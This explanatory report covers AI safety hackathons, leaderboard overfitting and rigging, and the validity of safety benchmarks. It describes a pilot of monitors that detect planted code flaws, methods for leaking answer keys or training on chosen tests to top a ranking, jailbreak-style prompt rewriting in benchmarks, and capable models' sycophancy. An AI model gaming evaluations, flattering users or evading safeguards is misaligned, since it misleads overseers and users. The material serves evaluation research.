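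Small samples also limit what hackathon projects can show. A team at a 2025 sprint compared five ways for an AI monitor to spot planted security holes in code, including a new method in which the monitor argues both sides. All five methods detected everything in a set of 20 code examples, so the experiment couldn't show which was best. Even if all 20 contained a planted flaw, a monitor that misses 14% of flaws would have about a 5% chance of catching every one. The experiment is still useful as a pilot because it shows that harder examples are needed, but someone has to run the follow-up.

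Participants' habits have the same effect as the deadline. Yixiong, who helped run a safety track at a large student hackathon at Georgia Tech, found that people wanted to use tools they already knew. Sixteen teams entered, and Yixiong judged six of the projects solid and relevant. In Mexico, many participants arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers learned this at a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, in time for mentors to steer teams towards research questions.

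### Do projects continue afterwards?

Researchers have tracked far more projects from ordinary software hackathons than from AI safety hackathons. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (McIntosh and Hardin, 2021) examined the public code of nearly 12,000 projects from student hackathons. About 77% of code changes came within the first week, and only 7% of projects showed any activity six months after the event.

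Code written for a hackathon project can stay in use after the project ends. In *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, Imam, Dey, Nolte and colleagues (2021) traced the files in 22,183 hackathon projects. Only about 9% of the files were created during the hackathon, which shows how heavily teams rely on existing code. Other projects later reused about a third of those new files.

*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) found that winners and technically well-prepared teams were more likely to continue their projects in the short term. Long-term continuation depended more on the team having varied skills and intending to reach more users. Projects with a burst of activity soon after the event were less likely to last, so an organiser who checks on teams after two weeks may misjudge which projects will continue.

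These rates don't transfer directly to safety research, because a policy report may have no code to update and a researcher can pursue an idea in a new repository. But 7% is so far below the nine in 16 from Bogotá that an organiser should wait six months and check on projects before telling a funder how many have continued.

### Recruitment or research?

Hackathons can help recruit safety researchers because they test people on work similar to the job. An employer learns more from watching a candidate design an experiment than from reading a CV, and an engineer can try safety research for a weekend without resigning. Apart says that 30% to 40% of its participants are mid-career technical professionals, who would find a full-time programme harder to join. One of them, Philip Quirke, went from an IT job with no AI experience to leading research at an AI safety company in under two years. Quirke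 credits Apart, but his experience may not be typical, since Apart chooses its best stories for its appeals.

Prince and Josh, two interns at the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, ran a 12-hour event to find potential founders, with about 30 people chosen from more than 160 registrations. In their experience, extra hours mostly go into polishing demonstrations, and a tight time limit separates the most talented builders from the rest. Both points may be right for finding builders, but researchers need the extra hours to run controls and look for mistakes, so such a short event may overlook careful scientists.

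Most weekend projects are too small to establish much, and few people develop them further. Apart has acknowledged that newcomers may spend too much time on fruitless research, and in 2025 it warned that its hackathons might face diminishing returns on novelty. But the research is cheap, and Apart publishes the losing reports as well as the winning ones, so later teams can learn from failures.

The aims of producing good research and bringing new people into the field can also conflict. A hub that selects applicants who already know the field will get better reports, as Bogotá did, but many of those people might have entered AI safety anyway. Complete beginners will probably write weaker reports, but any who stay in the field are more likely to owe their start to the event.

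### What sponsors get for their money

A hackathon costs Apart about $12,500, and Apart has reported sponsorships of $1,000 to $20,000. One large sponsor can therefore pay for a whole event and have a hundred or more people spend a weekend on a problem the sponsor chose. Apart openly offers to run sprints on funders' "priority areas".

Sponsors can influence which tools participants use as well as which topics they study. Goodfire, a company that sells software for examining the inside of AI models, worked with Apart on an event that tested its product. One project used the software to look for gender bias in how a model screens job applications. The team might have studied the same bias with another method, but free access and ready-made examples make the sponsor's method the easy choice when time is short.

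The hosts' interests can also change what counts as safety research. Prince and Josh required that every project contribute to AI safety and that it could grow into a business venture capitalists would fund. The second requirement favours products that companies will buy and excludes work whose benefits nobody can charge for. The hosts also advertised the event as "security" rather than "safety" to broaden its appeal.

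Local organisers have some influence over which topics get studied. Gelves proposed a track on autonomous weapons, and one of Bogotá's winning teams built a dataset of drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia. AI Safety México first mapped the existing safety work in the country, found mostly security and governance, and used that as the starting point for the tracks it agreed with other Latin American hubs. This made it easier to find mentors, but it also directed newcomers towards subjects people were already working on.

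It is harder to say whether the influence lasts beyond the weekend. Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research, which develops AI control methods, says an Apart hackathon created interest in the field that Tracy is "still reaping the benefit of". Apart's founder says the organisation prefers neglected subjects to those that funders favour. But the founder also said in 2025 that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to get, while money for bringing people into the field depended mostly on three funders. An organiser short of general funding has good reason to let a sponsor choose the theme.

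## What happens to research when a field competes on a public leaderboard?

Judges at a hackathon usually score a project once, at the end. On a public leaderboard, entrants get a score after every attempt, see everyone else's scores, and try again. This feedback can make people work harder, but it can also lead them to learn what raises their score rather than how to solve the underlying problem.

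### Does a ranking make people work harder?

In theory, a public leaderboard could either increase or reduce competitors' effort. Someone who sees that they are far behind may give up, while someone who thought they had done enough may see that they need to do more. Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied this in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, using data from 57 large contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests in making predictions from data, such as which species of plankton appears in an image. The contests had an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams.

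All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to estimate what would have happened without one. In their model, an entrant who finishes a submission decides whether to make another or quit by weighing the effort against the improvement in their chance of winning. The entrant can take rivals' scores into account if there is a leaderboard, but otherwise knows only their own scores and has to guess how good everyone else is. They fitted this model to the real contests and then simulated each contest with the leaderboard hidden.

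The leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. The extra submissions came mostly from the strongest entrants. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the best score was lower with a leaderboard. Leaderboards added the most submissions when each attempt was expensive relative to the prize, and when strong entrants' scores varied a lot. If the lead changes often, people who are behind have more reason to continue.

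Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois. They set up 44 contests of five students each, with a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions, and randomly gave half of the contests a leaderboard. Their results imply that contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in contests without one. The best score was about a third higher with a leaderboard.

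However, students in the contests without a leaderboard couldn't see even their own scores, so they had little reason to submit again. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of seeing one's own score and rivals' scores, which may be why the effect was so much larger than in the simulations. The simulations isolate the effect of seeing rivals' scores, but their accuracy depends on the model's.

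A sponsor might get even more effort by delaying feedback. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) models a contest in which each entrant works towards a success that arrives at a random time. In the design that produces the most effort, the sponsor hides all successes during an early phase, so everyone keeps working, and afterwards reveals each success immediately. This is a theoretical result about total effort, and more effort is useful only if the score still measures what the sponsor wants.

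### How repeated feedback leaks a test

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that researchers should ideally keep a test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain what goes wrong if they don't. If researchers fix *k* models in advance and test each on *n* items, the chance that any score is off by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For 1,000 models and 4,000 items, the chance that any score is off by more than four percentage points is below 1%.

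This guarantee no longer holds if entrants look at one score before choosing their next model. Blum and Hardt show how someone who knows nothing about the subject could exploit this. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, an attacker could submit 1,000 lists of random answers, about half of which would score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and, for each question, takes the answer that most of them give. Each list matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority answer combines these small advantages. The combined list should get about 61% of the 4,000 questions right, but still only 50% of any new ones.

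Honest researchers can do a milder version of this by accident when they keep every change that raises the score and drop the rest. The result is called adaptive overfitting, where gains on a test come from repeatedly adjusting to its feedback and do not carry over to new data.

Kaggle limits overfitting by splitting each test set in two, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but entrants can still overfit to the public one. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is designed to protect the public ranking too. It shows an entrant a new score only if the new entry beats the last displayed score by more than a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again.

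The table follows one entrant through five invented submissions, with a margin of one percentage point. Lower error is better, and the Ladder rounds each new score to the nearest whole percentage point.

| Submission | Actual error on the test | Error it had to beat | Error the Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | none | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 29% | 28% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 27% | 28% |
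| 5 | 26.6% | 27% | 27% |

The second submission was slightly better than the first, and the fourth was much worse than the third. In both cases the entrant sees only that the displayed score hasn't changed, so they can't tell which small adjustments happened to suit these test items. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown all five errors. The Ladder's drawback is that someone who makes a small but real improvement gets no credit for it.

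On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can create an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is now the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the worst possible error grows only as the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first error by ten and the second by about 1.26. The protection is weaker if one person opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

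### Why overfitting was rarer than expected

When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking barely changed, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. Later research found the same thing on a much larger scale.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had overfitted to the public leaderboard, their public scores should have been higher than their scores on the private part of the test. In most competitions the two were very close, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

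A few competitions had larger gaps, but these mostly had very small test sets or hadn't divided the items at random. One had only 90 public test items. Another had about 4,000 items, but they all came from brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Kaggle is a favourable case because entrants know a private test will decide the winner, so they gain nothing by overfitting to the public one. Academic benchmarks often have no second test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures for collecting images as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

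Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the lower scores on the new images. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on both tests, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. If researchers had only been learning the old test, their later gains should have shrunk or vanished on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

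*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that public test sets worked even though they shouldn't have. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the lack of overfitting. If researchers use the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder by hand. People can also learn from a leaderboard that they have overfitted to their own data. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of six contests, suggests that entrants noticed when a model that did well on their own practice data did worse on the leaderboard.

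### When the answers are in the training data

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies are about information that leaks slowly through scores. A score on 4,000 yes-or-no questions can take only 4,001 values, so it carries at most about 12 bits, and an entrant would need more than 300 submissions to work out all the answers. But developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then learn the whole answer key at once, even if nobody intended it to.

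This makes the older evidence much less reassuring. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research documenting such contamination among leading models. Outsiders can't easily measure its extent because the companies keep their training data secret. Developers can also train a model on the kind of question a benchmark uses without including the actual questions. That may teach the model something useful, but it makes comparisons unfair to developers who haven't done the same.

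Researchers have also become less careful about adjusting their models to a test. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly use the test set to choose a model's hyperparameters, such as how fast it learns. The paper suggests that they consider this fair as long as every model in the comparison is tuned the same way. It adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of the practice in such comparisons.

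### How many tests would a cheat need?

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests into one ranking. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of those tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a test is like bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first.

How a public leaderboard affects research depends on how it combines the tests. Leaderboards usually average the scores. An alternative is the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each test, averaged over the tests.

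As an invented example, say a leaderboard ranks 20 models by their average score on 20 tests, and your model trails the leader by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or 50 points in total. If your model scored 40% on one test, training on that test could raise its score to 100%, a gain of 60 points, and put it ahead of the leader. If the leaderboard used the mean win rate instead, a gain on one test, however large, would count for no more than moving up to first place on it. If your model came third on every test and the leader came first, you would have to train your model to first place on 14 of the 20 tests to overtake the leader.

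Gordienko and colleagues calculated this for every model on two real leaderboards: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They also ranked models by their median score and by pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tests. The table shows how many tests the developer of a typical (median) model would need to train on.

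| How the leaderboard combines tests | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 |

The typical model is far from first place, however, and developers of models near the top have more reason to cheat. On MMLU, the figures imply that two models could have overtaken the leader by training on five subjects or fewer if the ranking used average scores, but none could have under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could have come first by training on five tasks or fewer under the average, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore seems to protect the top of a ranking about as well as the mean win rate does.

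Both alternatives, mean win rate and pairwise majority, have drawbacks. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, so adding or removing one can change the order of the rest. Partly for this reason, the organisers of HELM, a well-known set of language-model rankings, used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although both leaderboards in the study had a clear winner.

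Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little practical protection, since ordinary software found the exact answer for both leaderboards. The researchers assumed that training on a test produces a perfect score and doesn't affect performance on other tests. But training on leaked questions may improve a score only partly and may make a model worse at other things, so a cheater would probably need more tests than the table shows.

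### Do leaderboards narrow a field?

Even if nobody cheats, a leaderboard can change which methods researchers develop. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and computational analyses to trace how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). Koch and Peterson attribute this "epistemic monoculture" to benchmarking. They think the focus on deep learning brought great achievements but kept the field from overcoming problems with explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

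Most sciences judge work through peer review and citation, and researchers gradually reach a consensus by weighing several qualities. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI research with this system. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review, summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks suit deep learning because developers can reliably raise its scores by making models bigger. If prestigious publications require a record score, a researcher's safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works. Several older approaches faded after about 2014, including Bayesian networks, support vector machines and boosting, which combines many simple models into a stronger one. Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks for this.

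The older methods may also have faded because deep learning was better, in which case the benchmarks worked as intended. These explanations are hard to separate without a similar field that had no benchmarks for comparison. Boosting, however, doesn't seem to have faded on Kaggle. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues thought it plausible that many entrants were using standard software such as XGBoost, a boosting program. If so, competition itself didn't eliminate boosting, and the narrowing may have had more to do with which tasks AI researchers chose for their benchmarks.

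Researchers can also reach a high score with little understanding of why their method works. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, notes that a new system often contains several changes, some of which raise the score while others lower it, so the total doesn't show which ones mattered. Diaz-Rodriguez would rather have researchers predict a specific pattern and check whether it appears. For example, training a model on blends of two images should make its output change smoothly as one image turns into the other. A small laboratory could test that prediction without beating any record. The proposal concerns what reviewers should value, and Diaz-Rodriguez still sees a use for benchmarks.

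### What researchers say about leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models, said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the current best. The two researchers in human–computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why they hadn't used larger models, which they couldn't afford to run.

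These differences suggest that leaderboards influence research mainly where reviewers use them to judge papers. But eight people, mostly students, are too few to establish a difference between fields. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through one university's computer science department and personal contacts. They also relied on participants' accounts of their work and didn't check their publications.

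Sadeghi and colleagues' main conclusion is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One said they had never checked a ranking. The conclusion probably describes the three language researchers better than the rest.

A leaderboard can also direct people away from the most crowded problems. One of the language researchers looked for areas where the ranked models did badly, because new research could come from those areas. Koch and Peterson's argument implies that researchers would instead make small improvements where scores are already high. Both can happen at once, and a researcher with little computing power has more reason to look for gaps.

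### Do competitors become alike?

In November 2026, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used a mathematical model to ask whether a shared leaderboard makes developers build similar AI systems. Each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and creative writing. Its payoff is

*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … − the cost of its investment,

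where *P*₁ is its average chance of beating a rival on the first skill and *w*₁ is the weight that the leaderboard gives to that skill. The model assumes that developers try to maximise their win rate and not their rank, and that everyone faces the same weights. To guarantee a stable outcome, it also assumes that returns on investment diminish quickly enough.

If all developers are equally good at turning investment into each skill, one stable outcome is that they build identical systems. If they have different strengths, they may specialise. One of Raman and colleagues' examples has two equally weighted skills and two developers, each four times as productive at one skill as at the other. Each developer invests one unit in its stronger skill and nothing in its weaker one. From there, a little more investment in the stronger skill would raise the developer's win rate just enough to cover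 the cost, and the same investment in the weaker skill would recover only half its cost, so neither developer has a reason to change.

But different strengths don't guarantee variety. In another example, the leaderboard gives one skill 65% of the weight, and two developers with very different production methods end up with almost the same balance of skills. The organiser can therefore influence what developers build by setting the weights. Developers in this model have no reason to invest in a skill with no weight for its own sake, much as the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example spends no time on care when only punctuality earns a bonus.

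Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings covered 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A developer that was ten rating points further behind the leader later improved by about 4.8 points more. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the 50th shrank by 66%.

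Developers still kept some of their own strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models, for example, were consistently weaker in the English category than their overall ratings would suggest, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing. There was little sign that all developers were converging on the same balance of skills, although the differences between categories shrank later in the period.

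As Raman and colleagues say, their results don't establish that the leaderboard caused any of this. Customers also want models that are good at coding, and developers copy each other's techniques, so lagging companies might have caught up without a public ranking.

Their findings also don't contradict Koch and Peterson, who were concerned with methods. Two models built in nearly the same way can have different strengths, so a field could offer users plenty of choice while exploring very few approaches to AI. The distinction matters for safety research because a weakness in a shared method could affect every model on the leaderboard.

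### The case for shared tests

A shared test makes it harder to present a weak method as an advance. If each laboratory chooses its own data and baselines, almost any method can look good somewhere. On a shared test, other researchers can see whether a new method beats the old ones. The ImageNet results suggest that this worked for years, since the models that led on the original test images also led on new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that competitions should set the standard for evaluating generative AI.

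A leaderboard can be good at separating strong methods from weak ones but still not show which of the strong ones is best. Blum and Hardt used the private test data from a photo-quality contest to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with the nine below it. Only two of the nine were significantly worse.

Shared tests also let outsiders compete, because the same scoring rule applies to everyone. Most of the Kaggle teams that Lemus and Marshall studied had only one member. Deep learning benefited from this openness. In 2012, when most computer-vision researchers were using other methods, a neural network by three University of Toronto researchers won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Convincing the field might have taken much longer if it had relied only on the opinions of established experts. The competition thus helped to overturn the prevailing approach, even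 though Koch and Peterson's critique would associate the same benchmark with a later monoculture.

Open entry is less useful when the score depends heavily on computing power. Anyone can submit to a language-model leaderboard, but few people can afford to train a model that would do well on it. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that pursuing record scores favours large laboratories for this reason. An organiser can reduce this advantage by limiting the resources entrants may use, as ARC did in its White-Box Estimation Challenge.

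Researchers who ignore leaderboards don't necessarily evaluate models more carefully. Seven of the eight people Sadeghi et al. interviewed relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other contacts. One had chosen ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in their laboratory. Most participants also tried models themselves, but other researchers can't check a private trial.

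## What do AI safety benchmarks and rankings measure?

A leaderboard will mislead people if its test measures the wrong thing, even when the top model got there without overfitting or rigging. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. It is rarely a problem in a contest to identify plankton, because each photograph has a correct answer. Safety tests have no equivalent, so somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as safe, and developers who compete on the test then work to meet that definition.

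### How much of a safety score is general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) started the current debate in *Safetywashing* by asking whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ability tests don't. If they don't, a company can train the larger model it had already planned and present the higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled the scores so that all the columns had the same average and spread.

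Next, they reduced each model's row to one number, its capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models (the first principal component). If *B* is the table and *v* is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is the *i*th entry of *Bv*. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

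Finally, Ren and colleagues compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark, with the benchmark scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation and called the result the benchmark's capabilities correlation. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6*D*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability. If they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 90%. If they rank 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, *D* is 36 and the correlation is −80%.

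| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
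| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding biased guesses when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues put the high figures in context by noting that ability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a test usually correlates better with a summary of 12 tests than with any single one. It is fairer to compare the high figures with a typical ability benchmark's correlation with the capability score. The score accounts for 71% of the variation, so that correlation is roughly the square root of 0.71, or 84%. The top four benchmarks in the table are all close to 84%, so they track general ability about as well as the ability benchmarks do.

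At the other end, Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. With 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 39% in either direction, so the three bias tests may have no relation to ability. On sycophancy, the more capable of these models flattered users more, and that correlation is too strong to dismiss as chance.

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may be more prone to safetywashing than tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

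A benchmark's scoring formula can affect what it measures as much as its subject does. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One measure of calibration is root mean square calibration error. Another is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. On a language test, calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%. Suppose one model answering yes-or-no questions is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model looks better calibrated because its Brier score is 0.09 and the other's is 0.24 (lower is better).

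These correlations describe one set of models from 2024 or earlier. If developers have since trained their strongest models not to flatter users, the sycophancy correlation could have disappeared or reversed. Leaderboard organisers would therefore need to recalculate it as new models come out.

### Should a safety test be unrelated to ability?

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. A sponsor who rewarded low correlations in a contest for new benchmarks might therefore award prizes to benchmarks with random scores.

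A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. If a medical chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more, its patients are still safer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but they think safety research should improve safety beyond what developers would achieve just by making models more capable.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on who is using the score. A hospital choosing between two chatbots should look at how often each gives dangerous advice, but a funder choosing between two research projects should consider how much improvement each would bring that would not have happened anyway. The same question arises with prizes.

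The funder could estimate that improvement by comparing each model with others of similar ability. In an invented example, models as capable as A usually score 70% on a truthfulness test, and models as capable as B usually score 88%. If A scores 78% and B scores 85%, B ranks higher, but only A's developer has done better than expected for a model of that ability. Such comparisons are possible even with TruthfulQA, because a correlation of 81.2% leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained, though some of that third will be noise.

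A benchmark that is useful in an experiment can also be misleading on a leaderboard. Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but that it misleads when used to rank different models.

Test designers can't control how others use their work. The BBQ bias test includes questions that give the model enough information to answer correctly, which its designers added as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with models' general capabilities, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on them as a safety result, according to Ren and colleagues.

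### What 210 benchmarks leave out

A benchmark may be independent of ability and still cover only a small part of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. Of these, 170 test known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of requests for harmful instructions. Another 33 search for new variants of a known problem, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. Five draw on problems that other machine-learning researchers have documented, such as models failing on data unlike their training data.

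Only two of these benchmarks are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. For one, Ethan Perez and others used language models to write tests and found, among other things, behaviours that get worse as models grow. The other, LLMArena, tests several AI agents together for problems such as herding.

This imbalance comes partly from the format. A fixed list of questions can't include a risk that nobody has thought of, and an open-ended search is hard to turn into a score that is comparable across models. Researchers could still use benchmarks for known risks and look for unknown ones in other ways. But people may mistake a good score for evidence about risks the test doesn't cover, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of their blind spots.

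Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In a benchmark that ignores severity, a rude joke and working instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Two of the four results they print don't follow from their formula, so the last column below shows all four recalculated from their refusal rates and frequencies.

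| Type of request | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests answered, per 100,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. If a benchmark averaged the four refusal rates, raising any of them by one percentage point would improve a developer's score equally. Per 100,000 requests, that increase would prevent 59 answers to sexual requests but only half an answer to requests about self-harm.

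The self-harm improvement may well be the more valuable one, since a bad answer about self-harm could lead to someone's death. The two improvements would be equally valuable if one such answer did about 120 times as much damage as one sexual answer. To decide, the developer needs an estimate of severity, which most benchmarks don't provide. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones, which may be much easier or harder to refuse.

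### The same answers, marked five ways

Even benchmarks that cover the same harms can give conflicting results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, November 2026) examined five benchmarks of harmful answers, all of which take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers.

Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI judge and its instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every set of prompts with every scorer, making 25 combinations, and applied them to 13 openly available models. Each model answered each prompt only once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so any difference between their scores comes from the marking.

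The table shows what happened to the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What counts against the model | Average unsafe score |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Answering specifically and convincingly | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complying with a request that breaks the policy | about 29% |
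| JailbreakBench | Including specific harmful details | about 12% |

A statement that a model is "12% unsafe" means little without the definition of "unsafe", and none of these definitions is obviously wrong. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might want it to refuse every question on the list, while a security agency might worry only about answers with usable details.

Changing the scorer generally affected a model's measured unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped scorers and 9.9 points when they swapped prompts. They call this comparison suggestive, because scorers had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models. Scorers with strict, explicit rules gave more consistent results. Unsafe rates from JailbreakBench's scorer varied by 5.6 points across sets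 of prompts, compared with about 14 points for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's scorers.

The order of the models also changed, which uniformly harsh marking would not cause. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, and the ranks of one model adapted for finance spanned nine of the 13 positions. A leaderboard is therefore least reliable for comparing models of similar safety, which is where buyers most need help.

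Agreement also depended on the type of harm. If two benchmarks both measure privacy, their privacy rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with the same benchmark's fraud ranking. Only four of ten categories passed this test. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where the same words can be harmful or harmless depending on context.

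The experiment used 13 small models, three of them with their refusals removed, so these effects may be larger or smaller for the leading commercial systems. The problem could be worse for those systems if competing companies' models have scores as close together as those in the middle of this ranking.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The newest set of public rankings avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes every result. The Frontier Hazard Tracker opened on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and now has reports on 78 models. It covers four catastrophic risks (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five broader ones, such as bias and data protection.

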